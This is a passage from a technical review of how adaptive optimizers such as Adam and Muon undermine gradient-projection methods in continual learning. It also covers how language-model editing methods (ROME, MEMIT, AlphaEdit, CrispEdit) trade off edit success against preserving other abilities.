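Removing the whole protected component can restrict learning of the new task too much, so some methods only multiply it by 1 − α. Suppose the protected direction is a single parameter whose gradient has a steady size |g|. Adam's numerator becomes (1 − α)g and its denominator, the root of the average squared gradient, becomes (1 − α)|g|, so the factor cancels and the parameter moves as fast as it would without protection. With α = 0.999 and a gradient of 0.01, the constant ε in the denominator slows the parameter by only 0.1%. At α = 1 the numerator is zero, so the parameter does not move.

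The cancellation takes time because Adam's denominator changes slowly. If α is 0.5 and nobody resets the optimizer, the parameter at first moves at about half its unprotected speed. It reaches 69% of the unprotected speed after 1,000 steps and 93% after 3,000, so a short test could miss the problem.

Adam cancels only part of the protection when the protected direction involves several parameters. For example, suppose the protected direction is (1, 1) and gradients vary equally and independently along it and along (1, −1). Halving the protected component then lowers both denominators by 21%, not the 50% needed for full cancellation, so the protected part of the step is 63% of its unprotected size. If most of the gradient lies outside the protected direction, the denominators hardly change and Adam preserves nearly all the protection.

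### Projecting after Adam

Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, encountered the failure in reinforcement learning. Their method finds the main directions of each layer's inputs on old tasks, gives each direction an importance λ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient's component along it by 1 − λ. An older method, gradient projection memory (GPM), is the case where every λ is 1. They used plain SGD for image classification, as had five earlier projection methods they list, but they used Adam to train an agent to play Atari games.

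When they passed projected gradients from either method to Adam in a sequence of three games, the agent forgot each game while learning the next. Each game could add at most 1 to the total score, which hovered around 1, as it did with no protection. GPM's failure suggests that the direction problem contributed, since GPM removes the protected component entirely and leaves nothing for Adam to enlarge.

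Saha and Roy fixed this by giving Adam the raw gradient and projecting the step it produced. With this version, called Adam-GP, the agent learned six games in turn and largely kept its scores on the earlier ones. The agent collected 12% more reward with scaled projection than with GPM. Adam-GP solves both problems because nothing rescales the step after the projection. It would not solve them if AdamW's weight decay were added after the projection, since shrinking the weights can also change old outputs.

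*Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already applied projection after Adam, in an algorithm called Adam-NSCL. After each task, the algorithm updates the covariance matrix of every layer's inputs, without subtracting the mean, and finds the directions along which those inputs are nearly zero. On the next task, Adam computes a step from the raw gradient, and the algorithm keeps only the part of the step that lies in those directions.

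If the old inputs had exactly zero component in the permitted directions, the protection would be exact for steps of any length. The first layer's outputs on old data would stay the same, so the second layer would receive the same inputs, and so on through the network. But few singular values are exactly zero, so the algorithm permits directions whose singular values are at most a chosen multiple of the smallest. On 100 classes of small photographs split into ten tasks, raising that multiple from 10 to 50 increased the average loss of accuracy on old tasks from 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Average accuracy still rose from 73.8% to 75.0%, because the network could learn the new tasks better.

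Projecting after Adam can stop the new task from improving, as the precondition-then-project row of the earlier table showed. Wang and colleagues give a proof that the new task's loss falls, but like ONG's proof, it uses the optimizer's proposed step where it should use the gradient. Training losses did fall in their experiments. Projecting in the preconditioner's geometry would avoid the risk, apart from the effects of momentum.

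### Giving Adam's two averages different gradients

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a different repair in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*. They put the projected gradient in Adam's numerator but keep the raw gradient in its denominator. The denominator then reflects the gradient's original size, so when the projection halves a component of the gradient, Adam's update for that component is halved too.

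They trained a language model with 256 million parameters on eight kinds of text in a fixed order, including news, scientific papers and code comments. Each contributed 50 million tokens. At each change of text, they extracted four main gradient directions for each group of parameters, and then subtracted up to half of the new gradient's component along them. Lower forgetting scores are better:

| Gradient in the numerator | Gradient in the denominator | Forgetting |
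|---|---|---|
| raw | raw (no protection) | 12.6 |
| raw | projected | 12.1 |
| projected | projected | 11.0 |
| projected | raw | 9.1 |

Separating the two averages more than doubled the benefit of projection, from 1.6 points to 3.5. The difference between 11.0 and 9.1 is large compared with the reported spread of 0.2 across three random seeds. The same change helped a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained on a sequence of tasks through small added matrices. Its forgetting was 21.9 without protection, 13.2 with the projected gradient in both averages, and 10.5 with the raw gradient in the denominator.

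To test whether the denominator was responsible, Hu and colleagues kept the projected gradient in the numerator and varied only the denominator. The ratio in the next table is their estimate of how much larger Adam's learning rate is along old directions than it would be with a raw denominator. The multipliers apply to the average of squared gradients, before Adam takes the square root.

| Average of squares | Learning-rate ratio | Forgetting |
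|---|---|---|
| projected | 2.11 | 11.0 |
| raw × 0.25 | 2.07 | 10.8 |
| 75% raw, 25% projected | 1.63 | 9.9 |
| raw × 0.9 | 1.11 | 9.5 |
| projected × 4.3 | 1.08 | 9.4 |
| raw | 1.00 | 9.1 |

Forgetting rises with the ratio. Multiplying the projected average by 4.3 makes the learning rates nearly equal and removes 1.6 points of the 1.9-point gap between the two methods. The paper attributes roughly 80% of the gap to the learning rate along old directions.

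These interventions may not isolate the old directions, though. As the formulas are written, multiplying the raw average by 0.25 halves every denominator, which is the same as doubling the learning rate for the whole model. Multiplying the projected average by 4.3 roughly halves the learning rate everywhere, and a model that takes smaller steps may forget less regardless of projection. But the score for learning a new kind of text within 500 steps was 44.9 in every row, which would be surprising if the overall learning rate had changed so much, so the code may have rescaled only the protected directions.

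The ratio of 1.63 is also hard to explain. A mixture that is 75% raw can't fall below 75% of the raw average in any coordinate, so for the same gradients, no parameter's step could grow by more than about 15%. The measurement may be flawed, because it projects the list of Adam's denominators onto old gradient directions. If the old direction is (1, −1) and both denominators are 1, the projection is zero, even though Adam divides both entries by 1.

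### How much of the gain comes from the denominator?

Hu and colleagues treat a protected direction as a single parameter. On that assumption, multiplying its gradient by 1 − α should raise its effective learning rate by a factor of 1/(1 − α), compared with a denominator computed from the raw gradient. Their measurements were within 8% of this prediction for eight values of α. They describe the calculation as a diagnostic that is exact only when the direction lies along a coordinate axis. They also say the denominator is one contributing mechanism and there may be others.

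Several of their results suggest that other mechanisms matter considerably. If the cancellation were complete, using the projected gradient in both averages would leave forgetting near its unprotected level of 12.6 for every α below 1. But forgetting was only 10.2 at α = 0.1, and it rose to 12.2 at α = 0.8. With the raw gradient in the denominator, forgetting was 10.0 at α = 0.1 and 8.6 at α = 0.8. Both methods are identical to unprotected training at α = 0, so removing the first tenth of the protected component apparently gave most of the benefit with either denominator.

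A related experiment shrinks each parameter's gradient separately, using importance weights from the diagonal Fisher. The single-parameter calculation should be exact in this case once the denominator has adjusted, so putting the shrunken gradient in both of Adam's averages should give no lasting protection. Doing so still reduced forgetting from 12.6 to 10.9. Using the raw gradient in the denominator reduced it further, to 9.7.

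The second row of the first table is also puzzling. Shrinking only the denominator enlarges steps along old directions, so it should cause more forgetting than no protection. In the main comparison it causes slightly less, 12.1 compared with 12.6. An appendix reports 13.4 for what appears to be the same combination, which is above 12.6, as the theory predicts. The 12.1 and 13.4 results differ by more than four times the reported spread of 0.3 across three seeds, so that spread evidently doesn't capture all the uncertainty.

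The comparison of optimizers supports the theory only in part:

| Optimizer | Projected gradient throughout | Proposed repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.0 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| AdamW | 10.8 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| AdaFactor | 10.6 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| SGD with momentum | 11.8 | 10.9 | 0.9 |

The gain is smallest for SGD with momentum, as expected. But SGD has no denominator, so its gain of 0.9 must come from some other difference between the two implementations, perhaps in how they treat momentum. If that difference also affects Adam, it could account for nearly half of Adam's gain, leaving much less than 80% for the denominator.

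Momentum can carry over unprojected gradients from before a change of task. Projecting the whole accumulated numerator, instead of only each new gradient, reduced forgetting slightly, from 9.1 to 8.9. Projecting both accumulated averages reduced it to 8.4, the best result in that comparison, which is some evidence against the view that the denominator should always stay unprojected.

Extra terms in the loss can cause the opposite problem by making Adam's denominator too large. Two optimizers from 2026, both called AdamO, keep a regularizer's gradient out of Adam's averages. *AdamO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from stored data, points out that a brief spike in the regularizer's gradient can keep the denominator large, and the steps on the task small, long afterward. It therefore adds the regularizer's correction after Adam's step and limits the correction's length to a fixed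 fraction of the step's length. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) makes the same separation for a regularizer that makes weight matrices approximately preserve the lengths of their inputs.

### A raw denominator doesn't fix the direction

The repair still scales the numerator after projecting it, so the direction problem remains. Using the raw gradient in the denominator can even create the problem. Suppose the stored gradient is (1, 1) and the new task's raw gradient is (3, 1) at every step, so its projection is (1, −1). If the projected gradient enters both averages, the denominators eventually become equal, and the step −η(1, −1) leaves the old output unchanged. With the raw gradient in the denominator, Adam divides the entries by 3 and 1, and the resulting step, −η(1/3, −1), changes the old output by about 0.67η.

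The repair also failed when the new gradient lay largely in the protected directions, unless Hu and colleagues reduced the strength of the projection. They measured overlap as the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in those directions, and built a sequence of texts with high overlap:

| Method | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| no protection | 13.2 |
| FOPNG | 12.8 |
| Adam-NSCL | 12.5 |
| replay of 0.5% old text | 11.6 |
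| projected gradient in both averages, fixed α | 12.6 |
| projected gradient in both averages, adaptive α | 10.8 |
| raw denominator, fixed α | 14.1 |
| raw denominator, adaptive α | 9.4 |

With a fixed α, using the raw denominator caused more forgetting than no protection. The adaptive version sets α to 0.5 × (1 − the running average of the overlap), so it protects less when the new gradient overlaps more with old directions. Protecting less can help because overlap doesn't distinguish between gradients that agree and gradients that conflict. If the new text would improve the model along an old direction, blocking that direction prevents a useful change.

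Most of the improvement from 14.1 to 9.4 comes from the schedule, since the denominator is the same in both cases. Comparing the two adaptive versions, 10.8 and 9.4, is the fairest test of the denominator. FOPNG and Adam-NSCL had no such schedule, so their results don't show that a projected denominator caused their failure.

The ranking at fixed strength also isn't stable. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues increased overlap by mixing old text into the new. When the mixture was 80% old text, forgetting was 12.2 with a raw denominator and 13.1 with a projected one, the reverse of the order in the table. Without any protection it was 6.9, because the model kept training on old text. Forgetting was again lowest with the adaptive raw version, at 6.4.

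The high-overlap sequence is extreme. Its median overlap is 0.52, while only 2.6% of the changes measured in the ordinary sequences have an overlap above 0.5. But the adaptive repair's advantage over FOPNG also grew on a longer ordinary sequence of 16 kinds of text, where forgetting was 10.2 with the adaptive repair and 14.7 with FOPNG.

The table's result for Adam-NSCL needs checking against the original algorithm. Hu and colleagues class it with the methods that put a projected gradient in both of Adam's averages, but in Wang and colleagues' published algorithm, both averages receive the raw gradient and the projection comes afterward. Wang and colleagues loosely describe training "by Adam with gradients projected" in one sentence of the 2021 paper, which may explain the confusion. The later experiments used an adapted version of the official code. If the adaptation moved the projection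 ahead of Adam, the score of 12.5 isn't a result for Adam-NSCL. If it kept the original order, a shrunken denominator can't be the cause of Adam-NSCL's poor score.

### The same problems under Muon

Muon replaces a layer's gradient UΣV' with UV', so it can undo a partial projection completely. Suppose a layer's gradient is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and we shrink its component along the second input by 90%, which gives diag(1, 0.1). Muon sets both singular values to 1, which restores the original gradient.

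Muon is safer than Adam when a method fully removes old input directions from a layer's gradient, as GPM does. Every row of Muon's update UV' is a combination of the rows of the projected gradient, so the update has no component along the removed directions. But orthogonal gradient descent only requires the update to be orthogonal to each stored gradient, and Muon can break that orthogonality. For example, if the stored gradient is diag(1, −3) and the projected gradient is diag(3, 1), their dot product is zero. Muon turns the projected gradient into the identity, and its dot product with the stored gradient is −2.

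*FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) applies its correction after Muon's orthogonalization. It compresses each row of the proposed step with a random matrix and compares the result with saved directions that represent past updates. It then subtracts part of any component that lies too close to a saved direction and converts the correction back to the original space.

FOGO compares new updates with old updates rather than with output gradients, so passing its test doesn't ensure that old outputs stay the same. The correction is also mild. In one experiment, FOGO stored up to 21 directions per stage of the network for each task, with weights that added up to 1, and multiplied the correction by 0.6. On average, this would remove about 3% of the new update's component along each direction.

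The random compression adds noise. With 128 dimensions, two rows that were orthogonal before compression typically have a cosine about 0.09 away from zero afterward. FOGO treated cosines above 0.10 as conflicts, so it would flag roughly a quarter of orthogonal pairs by chance.

FOGO nevertheless had the lowest forgetting in two tests. When a pretrained image classifier learned photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in varying orders, average forgetting was 15.5 points with Adam, 9.4 with Muon and 6.8 with FOGO. The difference between Muon and FOGO was about as large as the spread across runs. When a model with 7 billion parameters learned ten kinds of questions about images, total forgetting was 18.1 with AdamW, 17.4 with Muon and 7.1 with FOGO. These comparisons show that the whole method helped, but neither includes a run with the same correction applied before orthogonalization,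 so they don't show how much the order of those two steps mattered.

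## What should a model edit hold fixed: weights, layer inputs or outputs?

Many weight changes would teach a language model the name of a company's new chief executive, but they differ in what else they alter. Editing methods usually look for the smallest change that works, so they need a metric of size. Some methods measure the change in the weights, some the change in one layer's outputs on its usual inputs, and some the change in the whole model's outputs.

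### One fact in one layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They added noise to a subject's name, such as "Space Needle", so that the model tended to lose the answer, "Seattle". Then they restored its internal states one point at a time to see which brought the answer back. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers turned out to be important at the last token of the name. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites the second weight matrix of one such block.

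That matrix, W, turns an input vector k into an output Wk. Meng and colleagues call the input a key and the output a value, because they treat the layer as a memory that looks up facts about a subject. Let k* be the key for the Space Needle, and let v* be a value that would make the model answer "Paris". We need a change Δ for which (W + Δ)k* = v*, or equivalently

Δk* = r, where r = v* − Wk*.

This fixes the dot product of each row of Δ with k*. The shortest vector with a given dot product with k* is a multiple of k*, so the smallest Δ in Euclidean norm is

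Δ = rk*'/(k*'k*).

It changes the layer's response to any other key k by r(k*'k)/(k*'k*), and so disturbs every key that isn't at right angles to k*.

ROME minimizes the disturbance to ordinary keys instead. Let C be the covariance of these keys, the average of kk', which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. The average of ‖Δk‖² is then the sum of dCd' over the rows d of Δ. To minimize dCd' while keeping dk* fixed, we need Cd' to be a multiple of k*, so d' must be a multiple of C⁻¹k*. Scaling the rows to satisfy Δk* = r gives

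Δ = r(C⁻¹k*)'/(k*'C⁻¹k*).

The rows of the update point along C⁻¹k*, just as a natural gradient points along F⁻¹g. Meng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that W is already a least-squares fit to the old facts. Minimizing the disturbance directly gives the same formula without that assumption.

Suppose each key has two entries, with C = diag(10, 0.1) and k* = (1, 1). Ordinary keys then vary mostly along the first direction, so (1, 0) is a common key and (0, 1) is a rare one.

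| What the edit minimizes | Δ | Change for common key | Change for rare key | Average squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | r(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5r | 0.5r | 2.5‖r‖² |
| disturbance under C | r(0.01, 0.99) | 0.01r | 0.99r | 0.1‖r‖² |

ROME's metric cuts the average disturbance by a factor of about 25, but it nearly doubles the disturbance to the rare key. The two keys add up to k*, so their disturbances must add up to r under any metric, and the choice of metric only determines how r is divided between them.

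Descriptions of ROME sometimes omit the covariance C, which the original method uses. For example, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives the Euclidean formula as ROME's.

ROME has another safeguard besides the covariance. Meng and colleagues find v* by searching for a layer output that makes the new answer likely, with a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions for a prompt such as "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. The metric on Δ matters only after this search has fixed v*.

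### Many facts at once

MEMIT extends the idea to batches of facts and spreads the changes over several layers. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys to edit, R the missing parts of their values, and K₀ a large set of ordinary keys. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give MEMIT's objective as the error on the new facts plus ‖ΔK₀‖², the total disturbance to the ordinary keys. Its solution is

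Δ = RK₁'(K₀K₀' + K₁K₁')⁻¹.

For a single key, this update has the same direction as ROME's edit but doesn't quite reach the new value. With K₀K₀' = diag(10, 0.1) in the example, it makes 91% of the required change. When edits are made in sequence, the keys of past edits add another term inside the inverse.

Fang and colleagues replace the penalty on K₀ with a projection. Their method, AlphaEdit, finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀' with eigenvalues near zero, builds the matrix P that projects onto them, and uses a change of the form ΔP. If those eigenvalues are all exactly zero, then PK₀ = 0, and the layer's response to every stored key does not change, however large the edit. In practice, AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. A regularization term, λ‖ΔP‖², keeps the edit small.

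The choice of threshold can change the method into a different one. In the example, a threshold of 1 protects the common direction and puts the whole disturbance on the rare key, apart from the shrinkage due to λ. At 20, no direction is protected, P is the identity, and the edit is the Euclidean one. At 0.05, both directions are protected and no edit is possible.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on CounterFact, a test in which editors replace true facts with false ones. The edited model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Specificity, which measures whether neighboring facts stay intact, fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit did much better, but its 22-point fall shows that the guarantee for stored keys provides little assurance about facts that resemble the edited ones.

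Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, the share of cases in which the model preferred the new answer had dropped to about 49% on all four models they tested, which is no better than guessing between two answers. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J then rose back to 97.8% at 10,000 edits. They could not explain this recovery, which may be an artifact of the evaluation. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers are built differently from Llama's. Even where the scores matched those originally reported, the edited models wrote incoherent text. Fixing a bug in the text-generation code did not restore coherence after editing.

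### Does AlphaEdit's projection do the protecting?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's default P on Llama 3 was close to the identity, because only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold. When they removed the projection and kept the regularization, success on the new facts, paraphrases and neighboring facts hardly changed over most of the range of λ. But changing λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10 changed all three scores greatly. Lowering the threshold to protect more directions improved specificity but sharply reduced edit success.

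Without P, only a penalty on the Euclidean size of Δ and a term for past edits remain. The method is known for its null-space projection, but it may therefore work mainly by keeping the weight change small.

P's similarity to the identity is weak evidence on its own. If P removed only one of 10,000 directions, it would be almost equal to the identity, but it would still remove most of every key if all keys shared a large component along that direction. The comparison with and without P is better evidence, but it covers only the edited facts and their neighbors.

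Results from Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, suggest that P can matter a great deal for other abilities. They kept AlphaEdit's procedure and changed only the text used to compute K₀K₀'. After 20,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 10.9% with keys from Wikipedia and 79.9% with keys from text the model generated itself. The reference text affects AlphaEdit's formula only through P, so P must have influenced the result.

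The two findings may be compatible, since they concern different models and tests. Part of Kwon and colleagues' gain could also come from the number of protected directions, because a fixed threshold can protect more directions for one reference text than for another. Measuring GSM8K with and without P on the same edited model would help separate these explanations.

Yang and colleagues' method, FisherEdit, penalizes each entry of Δ in proportion to the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, computed on 1,000 exam questions. If default AlphaEdit behaves like a Euclidean penalty, comparing it with FisherEdit is close to a direct test of the two metrics. On CounterFact, FisherEdit raised the average of the three scores from 87.7 to 88.8 on Llama 3, from 76.8 to 79.2 on Qwen 2.5 and from 82.7 to 84.1 on Olmo 3. These gains are modest, and a better choice of λ for either method could change them.

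### What happens to abilities missing from the reference text?

In the two-key example, ROME protected the common key by allowing more interference with the rare one. Kwon and colleagues tested something similar at scale by varying the reference text. A direction that the model uses constantly for arithmetic may be rare in Wikipedia, so a covariance computed from Wikipedia would give little weight to changes along it.

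One experiment used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to an Olmo 2 model, whose pretraining data are public. Replacing the usual Wikipedia covariance with one from the model's pretraining mixture raised GSM8K accuracy from 35.2% to 48.5%. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 14.0% to 23.8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose less, from 52.7% to 55.2%. The replacement protected these abilities better, but success on paraphrases of the edited facts fell from 44.3% to 38.6%.

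The missing-domain explanation fits the math result better than the programming result. Kwon and colleagues also tried a different Wikipedia collection, taken from an open pretraining dataset. It presumably contained little code, yet it raised the HumanEval score to 23.2%, nearly as much as the full mixture did. The GSM8K score rose only to 37.8%. So something about how they prepared or sampled the Wikipedia text, not just its subject matter, must affect programming performance.

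Their proposed solution needs no outside data. The model generates text from a single random token, and the editor computes C from that text. Starting from the usual beginning-of-text marker worked less well, because the model then kept producing chat-style openings such as "Certainly!". The self-generated text often matched or outperformed the pretraining mixture. Kwon and colleagues' explanation is that later training changed the inputs that the layers receive.

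These experiments concern whole abilities, and the pattern for individual facts may be different. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that after an update to a nearby fact, popular facts were more likely than obscure ones to flip from correct to incorrect. This held in all four models tested, for facts up to five links away. The result seems to contradict the idea that edits mainly harm rare knowledge, but popularity in that paper depends on how connected an answer is to other facts, which is not the same as how often a key direction occurs in the reference text. A popular fact's key may be common and still lie close to the edited key. To test the prediction of the two-key example, we would need to make the same edits with and without C⁻¹ and compare the damage to facts with common and rare keys.

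### From layer responses to model outputs

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are all designed to preserve what one layer does, but users care about what the whole model does. Some changes to a layer's response have little effect on the model's output, so protecting that output instead should allow a wider range of edits.

For an exact edit to a fixed value, however, the output side of the metric has no effect on the best edit. Kwon and colleagues show this using the K-FAC approximation, with C as the input factor and S as the output factor. Any other change with the same effect on k* has the form Δ + E, where Δ is ROME's edit and Ek* = 0. Under the K-FAC metric, the cross-term between Δ and E is proportional to r'SEk*, which is zero. Adding E therefore can't make the edit smaller under this metric, whatever S is. The output side starts to matter when a method can choose the layer's new value.

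Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, take that approach. They fine-tune the weights to lower the loss on the new facts, subject to a limit on how much the model's other abilities change. If they measured this by the loss on ordinary text, its expansion would include a first-order term, because language models rarely stop training exactly at a minimum. They avoid the term by using a Bregman divergence. For a loss ℓ that depends on the model's outputs z, with original outputs z₀, this is

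D = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)'(z − z₀).

The last term subtracts the straight-line prediction of how the loss will change. Both D and its gradient are therefore zero at the original weights. Its second derivative there has two parts. One is the Gauss–Newton matrix, J'HJ, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs and H the second derivative of ℓ with respect to the outputs. The other part contains the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, multiplied by ∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z₀), which is zero at the starting point. So to second order,

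D ≈ ½δ'Gδ,

where G is the average Gauss–Newton matrix over the protected inputs. This holds whether or not the model has finished training.

For softmax models with cross-entropy loss, D equals the KL divergence of the new predictions from the old ones, as Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *CurvDelta*. D does not depend on the correct labels, because they enter the loss only through a linear term, which the subtraction removes. CrispEdit's constraint is thus the old-data Fisher constraint used in continual learning, with Wikipedia as the old data.

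Because of the subtraction, a small D doesn't guarantee a small change in the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two answers a probability of one half, and an edit lowers its log-odds by 0.1. The loss on that example rises by 0.051, but D is only 0.00125. The first-order changes may cancel over many examples, and they vanish if the update lies exactly in the null space of G, but they can remain if the null space is approximate.

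### Why preserving layer responses is stricter

Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's condition is at least as strict as their own when both apply to the same layer and the same inputs. For a layer input a, the weight change ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔWa and the network's output by approximately J_fΔWa, where J_f is the Jacobian of everything after the layer. If ΔWa = 0 for every protected input, the network's output on those inputs does not change. Every update in AlphaEdit's exact null space is therefore also in the null space of G.

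An update can change a layer's outputs without changing the model's output. For example, if the rest of the network uses only the sum of two of the layer's outputs, we can raise one and lower the other by the same amount, and the model's output stays the same. AlphaEdit would forbid this update, but CrispEdit would permit it.

However, the stricter condition, ΔWa = 0, keeps the network's output the same for an update of any size, while the Gauss–Newton condition does so only to first order. Suppose the rest of the network squares one of the layer's outputs, which is currently zero. The Jacobian is zero there, so CrispEdit permits a change of 1 in that layer output, which changes the final output by 1.

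The proof covers exact null spaces, but both methods use approximate ones. Suppose a layer has two inputs with average squares of 1 and 0.1, and two outputs whose gradients have average squares of 1 and 0.01. Under K-FAC, the curvature for each weight is the average square of its input times the average squared gradient at its output. Suppose also that an input-based method protects the larger input, and a curvature-based method protects weights with a curvature above 0.05.

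| Weight | Curvature | Input-based method | Curvature-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 to output 1 | 1 | forbids | forbids |
| input 1 to output 2 | 0.01 | forbids | permits |
| input 2 to output 1 | 0.1 | permits | forbids |
| input 2 to output 2 | 0.001 | permits | permits |

Each method permits two directions, at least one of which the other method does not permit. Which directions count as "low curvature" also depends on the units of the weights, whereas an exact null space does not.

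### A comparison that isolates the metric

Ikram and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which parameter directions to protect, using a network small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. They trained LeNet-5, an early image classifier, to 99% accuracy on MNIST digits and then fine-tuned it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. At each step, they removed the gradient's component in the protected directions, which they defined using the Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix, K-FAC, its refinement EK-FAC, or the covariance of each layer's inputs, as in Adam-NSCL. They recomputed the projection whenever the parameters had moved by more than 25%.

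Ikram and colleagues varied the threshold over a wide range and plotted accuracy on the old images against accuracy on the new ones, because comparing the methods at one threshold could have favored a space that happened to protect more directions. The Hessian gave the best trade-off, with the Gauss–Newton matrix close behind. K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to the Gauss–Newton results, but the input covariance did clearly worse. The network, data and objective were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the choice of protected space mattered.

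The experiment is weaker evidence about the argument for the Bregman divergence, which concerns models that have not reached a minimum. A network with 99% accuracy is probably close to a minimum, where the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix tend to be similar. The experiment also uses a single small network, and its protected data represent the old task completely, whereas Wikipedia represents the full range of a language model's abilities much less well.

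### The results on Llama 3

In their main experiment, Ikram and colleagues used ZsRE, a set of factual questions, to make 3,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. CrispEdit computed K-FAC on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned one matrix in each of five layers. Reliability is the percentage of edited questions that the model answered correctly in its own words, as judged by another language model. GSM8K and IFEval, a test of instruction following, measure how well the model kept its other abilities after the edits.

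| Method | Reliability | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edits | 2.1 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 39.5 | 29.6 |
| fine-tuning without projection | 46.8 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| fine-tuning one well-chosen layer | 69.5 | 75.5 | 70.1 |
| CrispEdit, all edits together | 80.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 |
| CrispEdit, edits in sequence | 71.1 | 74.0 | 70.2 |

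Each general test used 200 questions, so the GSM8K scores have a standard error of about 3 points. Chance could therefore explain the difference between CrispEdit's 76.0 and the unedited model's 73.5, but AlphaEdit's fall to 45.5 is far too large to be chance.

These two methods differ in many ways besides the metric. CrispEdit edited layers 19 to 23, while *LOKI* (2026) lists AlphaEdit's usual layers for this model as 4 to 8. CrispEdit lowers the loss on the answer directly over many steps, while AlphaEdit solves for fixed target values. AlphaEdit uses an absolute eigenvalue threshold to determine which directions to protect, while CrispEdit protects the top directions that together hold a chosen share of the total curvature. AlphaEdit also receives its edits in sequence. CrispEdit's sequential version does too, and its reliability is nearly the same as AlphaEdit's, but its GSM8K score is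 still 28.5 points higher.

Fine-tuning one layer is a useful control because it uses no projection. It matched AlphaEdit's reliability and kept GSM8K at 75.5. The choice of layer and training procedure can therefore preserve math ability without Fisher geometry, so we can't infer from the gap between CrispEdit and AlphaEdit how much the metric contributed.

Adam-NSCL is closer to CrispEdit in design, since both fine-tune under a projection, but its result is hard to reconcile with the theory. According to the proof, a null space built from layer inputs is more conservative, so Adam-NSCL should preserve more and learn less. On Llama 3, however, it preserved less than fine-tuning with no projection. Ikram and colleagues call it a more conservative special case of their method in one place and group it with "aggressive" editors in another. The proof assumes exact null spaces, so a loose threshold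 could explain why the result contradicts the theory, as could differences in layers or learning rates.

Reliability scores also reflect both learning and preservation. When the researchers supplied the correct beginning of each answer and checked only the next token, CrispEdit and unprojected fine-tuning both scored 99.1% and Adam-NSCL scored 98.8%, so all three had learned the facts. But the models edited by Adam-NSCL and unprojected fine-tuning sometimes repeated an answer such as "endangered species" over and over, and the researchers had told the judge to mark such repetition as wrong.

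The comparison also depends on CrispEdit's threshold, which Ikram and colleagues set to 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for two other sets of facts. With 0.9 on ZsRE, reliability drops from 80.5 to 71.2, about level with AlphaEdit, while the GSM8K score stays at 73.0. Tuning may therefore explain CrispEdit's lead in reliability, but not its lead on GSM8K. On CounterFact, the GSM8K score falls to 43.5 with a threshold of 0.5, so preservation is less robust to the threshold than the ZsRE results suggest.

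Another experiment fixed the share at 0.9 and varied only the amount of Wikipedia text used to compute the curvature. Reliability rose from 46.8 with no projection to 53.6 with 10 samples and 74.2 with 100, and GSM8K rose from 50.0 to 57.5 and then 75.0. There was no further improvement with 100,000 samples. The projection helps, but a rough estimate of the sensitive directions seems to be enough. Repeating the experiment with the input covariance in place of K-FAC would test the metric on a language model.

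After 10,000 edits, CrispEdit had a reliability of 77.4 and a GSM8K score of 71.0, while AlphaEdit scored almost zero on both. On the much smaller Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, CrispEdit's GSM8K score was 58.5 after 3,000 ZsRE edits, compared with 58.0 before, but its IFEval score fell from 48.3 to 32.8. The share of curvature that a threshold protects on Wikipedia text evidently doesn't determine how well the model will follow instructions.

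### The optimizer after CrispEdit's projection

CrispEdit projects the gradient, then updates the weights with Adam. Xiao and colleagues point out that Adam's scaling can move the update back into protected directions. CrispEdit's results therefore come from updates that only approximately satisfy its constraint, and Ikram and colleagues don't measure how far the updates deviate from it.

Xiao and colleagues' method, CurvDelta, builds the projection into the weights. It trains a matrix B and adds P_out B P_in to the original weights, where P_in and P_out remove the directions with the highest curvature on the layer's input and output sides. The change to the model therefore stays in the permitted space for any value of B.

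This also avoids projecting Adam's step afterward, which can raise the loss on the new task. Let Π be the combined projection and g the gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient with respect to B is Πg. If we ignore momentum and Adam scales this gradient by a fixed positive diagonal matrix P, the weights change by −ηΠPΠg. The loss on the new task then changes by −ηg'ΠPΠg, which is never positive.

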